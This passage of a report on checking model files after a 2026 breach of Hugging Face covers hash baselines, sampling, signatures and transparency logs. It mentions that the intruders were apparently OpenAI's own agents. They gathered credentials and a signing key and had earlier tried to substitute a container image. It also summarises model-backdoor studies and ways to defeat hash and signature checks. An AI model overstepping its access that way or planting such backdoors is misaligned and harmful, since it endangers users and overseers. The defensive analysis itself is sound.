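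Suppose the intruder had been a criminal group that wanted to spread malware through popular models. It might have had the same access but a 75% chance of using it, which would make p 30%. If Hugging Face had run the same search, with 50% detection power, and published the same sentence, the remaining risk would be 18% instead of 1%.

When Hugging Face first said on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering, it did not know whose agents had broken in, and readers had little reason to assume a harmless motive. OpenAI's announcement five days later should have considerably lowered readers' estimate of the chance of tampering, even if nobody had opened another model file. Later confidence in the models may therefore rest as much on who the intruder was as on what the investigators checked.

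Evidence about access can be stronger than evidence about motive. If a platform can show that the intruder had no credential that could write to any model, p is close to zero and even a poor search is enough. Motive is harder to establish, and it can change during an intrusion. These agents had already tried to substitute a container image inside OpenAI when they thought it would help them.

### Two statements about npm

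GitHub has twice had to say whether anyone had tampered with npm packages, and the two statements rest on very different evidence.

On 2 November 2021, outside researchers reported a flaw that let a user publish a new version of any npm package without permission. When a user sent a publishing request, one service checked that they were allowed to change the package named in the request's web address. Another service then updated the package named inside the uploaded file. An attacker could put their own package's name in the address and someone else's in the file. GitHub fixed the flaw within six hours of receiving the report.

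Finding out whether anyone had already exploited the flaw was harder, because the flaw was older than GitHub's records. In its statement of 15 November, GitHub said with "high confidence" that nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously during the period its records covered, which began in September 2020. The statement is real evidence for that period of about fourteen months. The search could not have detected any exploitation before then, so it gives readers no reason to change their estimate for the earlier period. GitHub deserves credit for giving the date. If it had written only that it had "no evidence of malicious exploitation", the sentence would have been true, but most readers would have taken it to cover the whole time the flaw existed.

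In the 2022 case, an attacker used stolen tokens to copy private npm code repositories, found keys to npm's cloud account in them, and got into the storage that held the packages. GitHub began investigating on 12 April and published its findings on 26 May. It reported that it had analysed logs and events and verified the hashes of "all versions of all packages". On that basis, it was "currently confident" that the attacker had not modified any published package or released a new version of an existing one.

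Verifying hashes can expose a package that somebody overwrote in storage, even if no log recorded the change. It does little to detect a new malicious version, which has no earlier hash to compare with, so GitHub needed its logs to find those. The statement does not say where the reference hashes came from or whether the attacker could have changed them too. If they were unreliable, d would be much lower. Even so, GitHub had checked every package for the most direct kind of tampering.

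GitHub's 2022 statement that it was "currently confident" is more reliable than the statement of "high confidence", although its wording sounds weaker, because GitHub said what it had checked and the check covered the whole registry. Hugging Face made its first statement about its models three days after it cut off the agents, while GitHub published its 2022 report more than six weeks after starting its investigation. A fast first notice is reasonable because users need to replace their tokens quickly, but it limits how much checking Hugging Face could have done before making the statement.

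### Checking only some of the models

A platform short of time may check only a sample of its models. Suppose an intruder altered 5 of 3 million models, and the platform picks 30,000 at random and uses a check that never fails on any model it examines. Each altered model has a 1% chance of being in the sample. The chance that all five are missed is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95%, so the platform has roughly a 5% chance of catching any of them. Finding nothing in the 30,000 models therefore belongs in the table's weakest column as evidence against five alterations.

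Checking more models raises the chance of detection slowly. The platform would need to check about 390,000 models for an even chance of catching at least one of the five altered models, and about 1.35 million, nearly half of everything it hosts, for a 95% chance.

If an intruder had altered 300 models, a random check of 30,000 would catch at least one about 95% of the time. So a clean result is good evidence against an automated campaign that changed thousands of models, but very poor evidence against a careful intruder who changed a handful.

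It makes more sense to begin with the models people use. The analyst firm theCUBE Research, citing only "recent studies", says 1.5% of Hugging Face's model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives the same numbers in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* and attributes them to Hugging Face's own report on open models for summer 2026. Hugging Face counts the downloads, so the figures come from the company whose models are in question, though they have no obvious bearing on the breach.

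The 200 most downloaded models are an even more convenient place to start. In an earlier report in the same series, Hugging Face (2026) wrote in March that they were about 0.01% of all models but made up 49.6% of all downloads. The two reports agree less well on rarely downloaded models. The share of models with fewer than 200 total downloads was about half in March and 85.6% by summer. New uploads cannot explain the jump. The platform grew from 2.43 million models in January to 2.96 million in August, and even if every added model had stayed below 200 downloads, the share would have reached only about 59%. Hugging Face probably changed how it counts, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but downloads are clearly concentrated in a small share of models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 most downloaded models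 on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The top 100 had 53.4% of the downloads within that group, and a single small model had 255.4 million.

On the summer figures, a platform that checked its most-downloaded 1.5% of models, about 44,000, would cover nearly every download. The share of users covered could be somewhat lower, because automated systems download the same small models over and over. This check would still be much better than a random sample of similar size, and it would very likely catch an intruder who wanted to reach as many people as possible.

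Downloads during and after the intrusion are a better guide for the ranking than lifetime downloads. Hugging Face's March report found that interest in a model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A list based on lifetime downloads would therefore put a model released in the week of the breach near the bottom, just when people were rushing to install it. Download counts also understate the importance of models that others build on. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivatives, which could inherit an alteration.

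An intruder with a particular victim in mind could alter a specialised model that only one hospital or bank uses, with perhaps 150 downloads in its lifetime, and would have no reason to choose a popular one. Checking the 44,000 most popular models would leave about 2.9 million others unexamined. If the five altered models were scattered at random across the platform, the check would have only about a 7% chance of catching any. If the intruder deliberately avoided popular models, the check would have no chance. The hospital or bank would have to check its own model or ask Hugging Face whether anyone had.

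## Comparing files with hashes recorded before the breach

A hospital that downloaded a model in June can check whether the platform still serves the same files. It downloads the model again, computes the hash of each file in both copies, and compares them. If the hashes match, the hospital is receiving the same files it received in June, even if the intruder went undetected or the logs are incomplete. This check gives a more direct answer than any search of the platform's servers. But many people have no June copy, and to check the files for all of them, the platform needs trustworthy old hashes for millions of files.

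### How Hugging Face identifies a file

Git stores small files, such as configurations, directly and identifies each one by a SHA-1 hash. Researchers have produced pairs of files that share a SHA-1 hash, but an intruder would have to match the hash of a file that already exists, which is much harder.

For a large file, Git stores only a pointer containing the file's SHA-256 hash, so that people who copy a repository don't have to download every old version of the file (Hugging Face, *Xet*). The pointer also gives the file's size, according to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*. In *XET*, Denis's (2026) independent specification of the storage protocol, the publisher's own software computes the SHA-256 hash during the upload. Because the pointer is itself a file in Git, its contents affect the commit identifier. If an intruder changes the weights, they will no longer match the pointer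 unless the intruder changes it too, which also changes the commit identifier.

Until recently, Hugging Face saved each large file in separate storage on Amazon's S3 service, under a name taken from the file's hash, as Hugging Face's *repositories storage* describes. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains the drawback, which was that even a small edit meant storing an entire new file.

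Xet avoids this by storing chunks instead of whole files. Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* sets a target of 64 KB per chunk, with a minimum of 8 KB and a maximum of 128 KB. Xet computes a hash for each chunk and packs chunks into containers of up to 64 MB. If two files share a chunk, even in different people's repositories, Xet can store it once. This saves space, but an intruder who overwrote a shared chunk would change every file that uses it.

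According to the same specification, nobody can modify a file's content once Xet has stored it, but that rule might not stop an intruder with the storage system's own credentials. If the intruder saved different bytes under an old name, the name would no longer match the contents.

Xet also gives each file its own hash, computed from the chunk hashes, and uses it to find the file's chunks. A large file has both a SHA-256 and a Xet hash, and the platform has to pair them correctly. If an intruder edited the pairing so that the SHA-256 of a good file led to the Xet hash of a bad one, every chunk would still match its own hash, and the list of chunks would match the Xet hash. The mismatch would appear only when someone joined the chunks and computed the SHA-256 of the whole file.

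### What the download software checks

Users' own software may not check a file's hash when it arrives. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol*, which sets out how to rebuild a file from its chunks, requires only that each run of chunks have the expected size after decompression. It mentions no hash check. Denis recommends that software verify hashes "when possible" but does not require it. Some programs may do more than either document calls for.

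The code for ordinary web downloads is similar. In an older version of Hugging Face's library, the function that fetches a file counts the bytes received and stops with an error if the total is wrong.

Checking a file's length catches downloads cut short by a broken connection, but it is a weak defence against tampering. Fine-tuning changes the values of a model's weights but not their number, so a fine-tuned copy in the same format will often be exactly as long as the original. The platform also supplies the expected length, so an intruder who controlled its responses could supply a false one.

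Users can run a stronger check themselves with `hf cache verify`, which compares files on their machine with the hashes on the platform, according to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*. hanouticelina (2025), the developer who proposed the command, explained that it fetches the platform's list of files for each revision and then hashes the local copies.

The command can detect different problems depending on when the user downloaded the model. If the download is fresh, it can detect stored bytes that don't match the platform's record. If the copy predates the breach, it can detect a changed record but not overwritten bytes, because it never fetches the stored file. It could then report that all checksums match while the platform was sending altered weights to every new user. Someone with an old copy should therefore download the model again to a separate folder, as the hospital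 did.

### Three checks with similar names

A platform that says it "verified the hashes" of its models could mean any of three things.

The platform may have compared one list of hashes with another, such as the hashes in its repositories with those in its storage database. This is quick because it doesn't require reading the model files. It finds a record that someone changed in only one place, but it can't find overwritten bytes in the files.

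The platform may have recomputed hashes from the stored files and compared them with its own records. This check would find overwritten and damaged files if the records are right.

Or it may have compared the recomputed hashes with an independent baseline, a record kept where the intruder could not have changed it.

Suppose the hash of a model's weights begins with 3f9a. An intruder replaces the weights with a file whose hash begins with c41b, then writes c41b into both the pointer and the storage database. When the platform compares the two records, they match, and when it hashes the file again, it also gets c41b. The platform can truthfully say that every hash on its systems is correct. But a publisher who recorded 3f9a before the breach can show that the file has changed.

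*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that saves a model together with a record of its hash and checks the two against each other before loading the model. In tests, the tool rejected the model when only the file or only the recorded hash had been changed, but accepted it when Dhekne replaced both the file and the record. These were single constructed cases, meant to confirm that the software works as designed, so they don't indicate how often real attacks would succeed. They do show that the weakness lies in where the record is kept, since the tool computed every hash correctly.

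Modelstamp can also protect the record with a secret key, which stops someone without the key from forging a new one. Even with this protection, it accepted an older file accompanied by its genuine older record. Similarly, an intruder on a model platform could move "main" back to an old revision with a known flaw, and all the hashes would be correct. A good baseline therefore also has to record which revision each branch and tag pointed to.

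| What the intruder changed | Comparing the platform's own lists | Re-reading the files and using the platform's records | Re-reading the files and using an independent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bytes only | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Stored bytes and every matching record | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| The revision that "main" points to | Misses it if every list agrees | Misses it | Finds it if the baseline covers branches |
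| Stored bytes, restored before the check | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### Where independent hashes could come from

The best source of these hashes is usually the publisher, who knows which files they meant to release. They need only the SHA-256 hash of each file from the original upload, not the files themselves. Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, includes a command that checks a downloaded model against a list of checksums, but it only works for models downloaded directly from Meta. Many smaller publishers probably keep no such list, and some treat Hugging Face as their backup.

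Users' caches are the largest source. Because the library labels each download with its commit identifier, a popular model may have thousands of identifiable copies on machines the intruder never touched. A platform could ask users to send in the hashes of their old copies. One report would prove little, because the sender might be mistaken or be the intruder, but matching reports from a hundred unrelated users would be hard to fake. Copies downloaded during the breach are also valuable, because comparing them can reveal whether the platform sent different files to different people.

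Users can easily destroy this evidence by accident. The command `hf cache prune` deletes any cached revision that no branch or tag refers to. If a user downloads an altered "main", that branch may no longer refer to their copy of the earlier revision, and the next prune would delete the good copy and keep the altered one. A platform that announces a breach should ask users not to clear their caches.

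Companies sometimes keep shared copies of models for their staff. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes how to run a cached version of the platform inside Artifactory, JFrog's software for storing packages. Such a cache may hold exactly the models the company depends on, but it is useful as a baseline only if it keeps old versions. A cache that automatically replaces each file with the newest version would also copy an alteration.

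A paper that gives the full commit identifier of the model it used provides a baseline, because the identifier is a 40-character hash that depends on every file in that revision. A program that pins a revision provides the same baseline. To use it, an investigator would copy the repository's Git data, recompute the hashes up to the commit identifier, and then check each large file against the SHA-256 in its pointer. Asking the platform for that revision is not enough, because the platform could return the wrong files under the right identifier.

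A university or security company could also save the hashes of public models every night, since they are available without downloading the models. It could do this for the roughly 44,000 models that account for nearly all downloads. It would not know whether the stored files matched their hashes, but after a breach it could give investigators a copy of the platform's records from the day before the intruder arrived.

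Only the platform can make this comparison for every model, including the private ones. It can do so without backing up the models, as long as it keeps a list of their hashes. If three million models had 20 files each, their SHA-256 hashes would take up about 2 GB. File names and commit identifiers would add to that, but not enough to matter. The list has to be kept where nobody can overwrite it using credentials stored on the platform's ordinary servers. A backup that the agents could have changed with any of the keys they collected in July would not have been independent.

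### What it would cost to re-read everything

Dhekne measured how long Modelstamp took to verify files of different sizes. A 1 GiB file took 3.334 seconds, or about 307 MiB per second, and smaller files were verified at a similar rate. At 310 MiB per second, a user could check a 16 GB model in about 50 seconds. One pebibyte, slightly more than a million gigabytes, would take one worker process about 40 days, but a thousand workers could check it in about an hour.

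Hugging Face stores much more than that. *From Files to Chunks* (2024) reported over 30 petabytes in November 2024, and the company's undated storage documentation gives 45 petabytes. Both figures include datasets and Spaces as well as models. At Dhekne's rate, one worker would need about 1,600 days to process 45 petabytes, but a thousand workers would need 38 hours.

The platform has probably grown since then, but in the eleven days between Hugging Face's first statement about the breach and its detailed timeline, a thousand workers could have hashed about 300 petabytes, nearly seven times the documented total.

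These estimates are optimistic because Dhekne's test measured only how fast a computer could hash files already in its memory, and left out the time needed to fetch them from storage. A thousand workers hashing at full speed would need about 325 GB per second from a storage system that was also serving the platform's users, so fetching the data would probably take longer than hashing it.

Xet also makes the work larger than the amount of stored data suggests. It stores a shared chunk only once, but computing a file's SHA-256 requires all of the file's bytes in order, so a chunk that appears in fifty files must be hashed fifty times. The platform could save time by first reading each stored chunk once, checking its hash, and calculating the Xet hashes of whole files from the chunk hashes. That would catch overwritten chunks, but it would miss a record that pairs a SHA-256 with the wrong Xet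 hash.

Hashing only the most popular models would take far less computing. If the 44,000 most downloaded models averaged 20 GB each, which is a guess, their current files would total 880 terabytes. A hundred workers could hash them in under eight hours, so the computing required is a poor reason for leaving popular models unchecked. Collecting old hashes from publishers and users and investigating mismatches would take much longer.

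### When matching hashes mislead

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, which is reassuring only if the file was correct then. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found a case where the file was already wrong, with no attacker involved. Xun was studying Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of training), which researchers use to see when a model acquires an ability.

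Before using any checkpoint, Xun hashed its weights and required every checkpoint of the same model to have a different hash, since training should have changed the weights in between. One widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B failed the test because checkpoints with different labels contained identical weights. A separate GitHub report in March 2026 described the same problem in checkpoints from the first 6,300 steps of training. The files loaded without errors, and checking their sizes would not have exposed the mistake. A researcher who used them could have concluded that the model learned nothing during that period.

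Xun could detect the mislabelling without knowing the correct hashes, because files that should have differed were identical. A platform could run similar tests across its own records with very little effort. But comparing the mislabelled files with a baseline recorded after the mistake would not reveal it, because they would match. Investigators also cannot assume that a mirror is accurate. An audit that Xun cites traced five generations of copies of this model and found that the earliest was intact but the standard version in the fifth generation was faulty.

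The same problem arises if an intruder altered a file before anyone recorded the baseline. The agents were active in May, so even hashes recorded in June might be too late.

A comparison can also miss changes if it covers too little of the model. Some formats, including ONNX, store a computation graph, which specifies what operations to perform with the weights and in what order. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added a backdoor to two small language models by changing their graphs. The original models never complied with a set of harmful requests. When the requests included a secret phrase, one altered model complied with 62% of them and the other with 70%. Without the phrase, the altered models' answers looked normal, and the change slowed them by only about 1.2%.

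A check that hashed only the original weights would have passed both altered models. A SHA-256 of the file containing the graph would change after the edit, and Hugging Face computes its hashes from whole files, so Schulz and colleagues are too broad in concluding that traditional model checksums don't work against this kind of change. The danger is that a platform or user checks the large weights file and ignores the smaller file beside it. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the full graph and publishing the hashes of trusted releases in a shared registry. The same advice applies to tokenizers, chat templates and configuration files.

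### Changes that leave nothing to compare

Someone who pushes a new revision with a stolen token creates files with no earlier hash to compare against, and the old revisions still match the baseline. If anyone changed a model with the user credentials that OpenAI's agents found, comparing hashes would not have shown that the change was unauthorised.

Hashes recorded before the breach would still have left investigators with much less to check. If the old revisions matched, they would only have had to examine revisions added since the hashes were recorded, and they could have asked each publisher whether the new revisions were theirs. This check depends on publishers replying and remembering. The platform also has to reach the real owner, since an intruder who controls the account could confirm the change.

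Some models have no copy outside the platform. A company may have uploaded a private model and deleted its own files, and many public models have so few users that perhaps nobody saved a copy. One saved copy would be enough for a comparison, but the platform would have to find the person who has it.

Files in the platform's newer storage buckets are harder still to check. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* recommends buckets for material such as training checkpoints, and describes them as changeable and without version history. With no earlier commit to compare against, the owner needs a separate record of each file, such as a hash, made before the breach.

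If neither the owner nor any user recorded the files' hashes before the breach, the only possible baseline is one that the platform made and kept out of the intruder's reach. Without it, the platform can check that the files match its own records, but they would also match if the intruder had altered the files and updated the records to fit.

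## Signatures and public logs

If a publisher signs a model before uploading it, anyone can check it for changes without searching for old hashes. The publisher creates a pair of keys and signs the model with the private key, which they keep secret. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key. As long as the algorithm is sound, nobody can make a valid signature without the private key.

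Suppose the publisher in the earlier example had signed the weights file whose hash began with 3f9a. The intruder could still have replaced it with the file whose hash began with c41b and rewritten every record on the platform, but could not have made a valid signature for the new file. The signature can therefore stay on the breached platform, next to the file, as long as the public key comes from somewhere the intruder could not change. One key can cover every model a publisher releases, whereas checking hashes requires a trustworthy old hash for each file.

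Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a matching hash can't show that a file was ever the right one. A valid signature does show that a particular publisher approved the file, though a publisher can also sign a malicious one.

### Signing a whole model

An intruder could change the tokenizer without invalidating a signature that covers only the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a format that covers all of a model's files at once. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) say that the publisher's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the software then packs the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them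 into one extra file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.

A user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. If someone has edited the chat template, its hash won't match, and if they have also edited the manifest, the signature will be invalid. The user should run these checks before loading the model, because opening an older PyTorch file can run code.

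The user also has to tell the software whose signature to accept, since an attacker can validly sign a model under their own name. IBM tells users of its Granite language models to accept only the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, as confirmed by IBM's login service. If a user copies the expected identity from the model's page on a breached platform, the intruder may have written it.

An intruder can also delete the signature. Most people who download models don't expect one and wouldn't notice it was missing, so signing mainly protects users whose software refuses unsigned models.

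### A test on a backdoored model

In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried a signature check on a model they had altered. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model with 176 billion parameters, has a memory component that looks up stored values for short runs of text and mixes them into the model's calculations. The researchers retrained six tensors, or arrays of numbers, that control how the model uses this memory. These tensors hold 0.019% of the model's parameters. The altered model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one test set when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and with 0.9% when it didn't.

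The researchers had a signed manifest for the original model. Their verifier accepted that model and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six tensors they had changed. The rejection was expected, since any sound hash would have changed too. The more useful finding is that the manifest must cover more than the main network and the memory's large table of stored values. The attack left both untouched, so a check of only those parts would have passed the backdoored model. Because the verifier names the changed tensors, an investigator can also see where to look, which a single hash of a huge file would not show.

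Fogel and colleagues say their check can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it, an intruder in the signing system or build pipeline, or a change made after the check. They also describe an attacker who gets into a model platform and can "rewrite and re-sign" its files. Users who trusted the platform's signature would then accept a backdoored model.

Checking a model later in the loading process leaves less time for someone to change it afterwards. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built a system that hashes a model on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it, once the weights are in the GPU's memory. The system is meant to catch tampering on the platform, in transit or on the user's own disk. On one GPU, hashing was up to 269 times as fast as on an ordinary processor, but at most about 30 times as fast with SHA-256, which modern processors have special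 instructions to compute.

That speed could make it practical to check a model every time it loads. But the largest model in the tests had 1.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the Qwen model. Sentry's model check also covers only the weights, so detecting a tampered tokenizer would require a separate check.

### Certificates that last ten minutes

Signing with a long-lived key works only if the publisher protects the key. Maven Central, the main registry of Java packages, requires signatures, and Nesbitt writes that many publishers meet this requirement with a key they made on a laptop in 2014 and never thought about again. A thief who copies such a key can sign files in the publisher's name for years.

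Sigstore, a free signing service and OpenSSF project, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub or an employer's login service, and receives an identity token. The publisher's software creates a new key pair. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to the publisher's identity. The software signs the model and deletes the private key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signature and certificate then go into a public transparency log.

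Someone who downloads the model a year later will find that the certificate has expired. They can still accept the signature if they can use the log entry or a signed timestamp to confirm that the publisher signed during the ten minutes the certificate was valid.

A transparency log is a public record that people can add to but that its operator cannot rewrite without detection. The log's software hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one root hash is left. Changing or deleting any old entry would change the root. The operator can prove that a particular entry is in a log of a billion entries by supplying only about 30 hashes, because each one accounts for half of the remaining tree. Anyone who saved last month's root can ask for proof that today's log contains everything in last month's, in the same order.

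The operator could still keep two logs and show them to different people. Each log would look consistent, but their roots would differ, so two people who were shown different logs could detect the deception by comparing roots. The guarantee therefore depends on outsiders making that comparison.

### Catching a file sent to one user

Hashing the platform's stored files cannot reveal that an intruder sent an altered copy to a single customer. A public log can help if the customer's software accepts a model only when it has the publisher's signature and a log entry. An intruder who controls only the platform can't produce either. If the intruder has also stolen the publisher's login, they can produce both, but only by entering the altered model in the public log under the publisher's name.

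The publisher can run a monitor, a program that reads new log entries and reports those made under a given identity. If the publisher has signed three releases and the monitor finds four entries, someone else has used its identity. The log contains a hash of the model that person signed, but not the model itself or a record of who downloaded it, so the publisher would have to announce the hash and ask users to check their copies.

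The log can also help if nobody was monitoring it during a breach. Sigstore runs the public log on separate servers, so an intruder on the model platform can't delete entries from it. Afterward, a publisher could review every entry under its name, including those from months before the platform noticed the breach.

Google, which helped develop the signing software, goes too far when it says that public logging makes it impossible to show users different versions, "so any user would get the exact same model". A log records what people signed, not which version a platform sent to each user. An intruder could send the bank a two-year-old release with a known flaw, and the signature and log entry would both be genuine.

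Signing each commit in Git doesn't solve this either. Nesbitt cites a 2016 paper showing that a hostile server could move branch pointers to serve vulnerable code even when every commit was signed. The Update Framework (TUF), a security design for software registries, addresses the problem by also signing the list of current files. The keys that approve files stay offline, and the registry's online servers hold only a key for confirming that the list is up to date. Each new list has a higher version number, so software that has seen the latest list rejects an older one. An intruder who takes over the online servers can't approve a changed file or send that software back to an earlier release.

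A model platform would have trouble copying this exactly, because its users upload changes all day and nobody can fetch a key from a safe for each one. Publishers would probably have to sign their own lists.

### Who made the signature

"The model is signed" can refer to three kinds of evidence. An author's signature shows that the publisher approved the files. A platform's signature shows that the platform approved them, usually when it received them. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where a file came from, often naming the source code and the automated process that built it.

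Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that signing by the registry is easier for publishers, but doesn't let users detect malicious changes made while the registry is handling the package. npm signs JavaScript packages this way, which lets users detect a package that a third-party mirror has altered (*About registry signatures*). However, Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a legitimate one.

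Attestations helped investigators after attackers compromised Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition models, in December 2024. According to Nesbitt, the first malicious releases on PyPI, the Python package registry, came out of the project's own release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those releases had no attestations, so investigators could tell the two groups apart. A user who insisted on an attestation would have rejected the later batch but installed the earlier one.

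The table assumes that users' software requires the evidence in question, and that authors sign with an identity the platform does not control.

| What the attacker controls | Author's signature | Platform's signature | Provenance attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Altered files fail the check | Altered files fail only if the attacker can't use the platform's signing key | Altered files have no matching attestation |
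| A stolen user token | The upload lacks the author's signature | The platform signs the upload as usual | The upload has no attestation from the build process |
| The build system | The author, or the build system itself, signs the bad files | The platform signs the upload as usual | The bad files have a valid attestation, which helps investigators trace them |

In July, OpenAI's agents held 14 user credentials with write access. If the account owners had signed their models with keys kept elsewhere, and users had checked the signatures, a model that an agent pushed with one of those credentials would have failed the check.

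None of the three stops an attacker who controls the build system. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) reports that backdoored software in the SolarWinds attack went undetected for months partly because it had a valid signature. Rebuilding a model independently is a better defence against such an attacker.

Some signatures depend on the platform as well as the author. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's platform for datasets and models, that signs each model automatically during upload. The signature names the uploader, but Kaggle confirms the uploader's identity. Automatic signing takes no effort from uploaders, which is a real advantage because few people sign models by hand. It also means that someone with a stolen account would get valid signatures in the victim's name.

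A breach of the platform could be worse. In July the agents took a key that Hugging Face used to mark identity tokens as genuine. Someone who stole an equivalent key from a platform that worked like the Kaggle prototype might be able to sign as any of its publishers. The signatures would at least appear in Sigstore's log, where publishers could find them.

Attestations can also depend on a name that someone else can later claim. In October, Zorz (2026) reported in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that anyone could publish to more than 1,500 packages by claiming abandoned GitHub repository names, because npm identified trusted repositories by name instead of by a permanent number. A malicious release made this way would probably have had a valid attestation, since npm creates one by default for most trusted publishing releases. GitHub has since shipped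 fixes. The weakness closely resembles the reuse of deleted account names on Hugging Face.

### How many models have signatures

Nobody appears to have measured what share of popular models has a signature in the OpenSSF format. An outsider could get a rough count fairly easily by searching the file lists of the most downloaded models for signature files, though this would miss any signatures that publishers keep elsewhere.

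The clearest adopter of model signing is NVIDIA, which agreed in September to buy Hugging Face. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its catalogue, since March 2025. These include a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose signature shows that NVIDIA approved the files, not that Meta did. NVIDIA also instructs users to download from NGC the certificate they need to check signatures. An intruder who controlled NGC's servers could therefore replace the model, signature and certificate together, and only users who had saved the old certificate or obtained it elsewhere would notice.

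IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. Google was still prototyping signatures on Kaggle in July 2025, according to Pearcy.

Hugging Face offers an older and more limited form of signing. Its guide *Signing commits with GPG* explains how a publisher can sign individual commits with GPG, a long-established encryption program. If the publisher has added their public key to their account, the site shows a "Verified" badge beside the commit. Signing is optional, and the guide doesn't mention the OpenSSF format. A signed commit protects every file in the revision, not only the signer's latest edit, because the commit identifier depends on all of them.

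The badge is weak evidence after a breach because Hugging Face decides where to show it. An intruder with enough control could add a key to a publisher's account, or perhaps just display the badge. Users who want to check a signature themselves need the publisher's key. When someone asked where to find these keys in the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, the reply was that Hugging Face had no such feature and no date for one. Schorlemmer and colleagues later asked its engineers for access to the keys and were refused. A publisher can still post the key on their own website.

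Those researchers also counted signed commits on Hugging Face. Across about 100,000 models with at least five commits each, they found 2.02 million commits from 2023. Publishers had signed about 1,240 of these, and Hugging Face had verified only 296, or roughly one commit in 6,800. The researchers note that Jiang and colleagues had found a similarly low signing rate there in 2023. The figures show that very few publishers used the signing option Hugging Face gave them, but they are three years old and don't cover the OpenSSF format, which came later.

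In the same year, publishers signed 97.1% of the files the researchers sampled from Maven Central, which requires signatures. Nesbitt (2026), in *Two factor authentication across package registries*, confirms the rule still stands. A requirement doesn't guarantee useful signatures, though. About a quarter of the Maven signatures failed verification, nearly always because of a problem with the public key, such as an expired or missing one. On Docker Hub, which has a built-in signing tool, the researchers found no invalid signatures, but publishers had signed only 1% of releases.

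Schorlemmer and colleagues also looked for increases in signing after well-known attacks and found none. If model publishers behave similarly, the July breach will do little to make them sign unless platforms change their rules or make signing automatic.

Package registries have been moving towards automatic signing. Nesbitt's October 2026 survey describes how npm introduced provenance attestations in April 2023 as an option that publishers had to turn on. Since July 2025, npm has created them by default for packages published through a supported automated process. PyPI has supported attestations since November 2024, and its standard publishing tool creates them by default for projects that use a similar process. RubyGems merged automatic attestations in April 2026. PyPI stopped accepting GPG-style signatures in 2023, and Nesbitt says almost nobody had been able to verify them. Hugging Face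 still uses GPG-style signatures for its badge.

For most models on Hugging Face, users probably had no author's signature to check the company's July statement against. Publishers who start signing now should sign their own original files. If they sign a copy downloaded from the platform, they could be approving an altered model.

### Weaknesses found in late 2026

On 3 December the security company Chainguard disclosed a serious flaw in Sigstore. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, an attacker who stole one identity token could keep forging valid signatures in the victim's name forever, even though the certificates expire after ten minutes.

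The flaw involved Ed25519, a signature algorithm based on points on a curve. A signature consists of a point R and a number S, and it is valid if

S·B = R + k·A

Here B is a fixed point that everyone uses, A is the signer's public key, and k is a number computed partly from the signed message. Sigstore accepted the curve's identity point as a public key. This point behaves like zero in addition, so k·A disappears from the equation. The message then has no effect on the result, and one fixed signature is valid for every file.

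The attacker would use the stolen token to get a certificate for this defective key, then get the fixed signature timestamped before the certificate expired. The same signature works for any file, so its timestamp does too. A year later, the attacker could attach both to a new malicious model, and a user's software would accept it as signed by the victim during the certificate's ten-minute lifetime.

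Sigstore's maintainers fixed the Go, Rust and Python libraries on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the problem. The OpenSSF signing tool is built on the Python library, so anyone who uses it to check models needs the update. The flaw did not let anyone forge a signature with another person's properly made key, so publishers don't need to replace genuine signatures. Software can easily recognise the defective key if it checks for it, but a model that passed a check with the old software could be a forgery, and users should check it again.

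Docker's *CVE-2026-48758* describes a smaller flaw in Sigstore's JavaScript library, which let someone change the label for the type of signed content without invalidating the signature. Both flaws came from how the software handled unusual input, and an update could fix them.

A weakness in the underlying mathematics would be harder to repair. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding the methods, but they see no immediate threat to the public. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* that the US government's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

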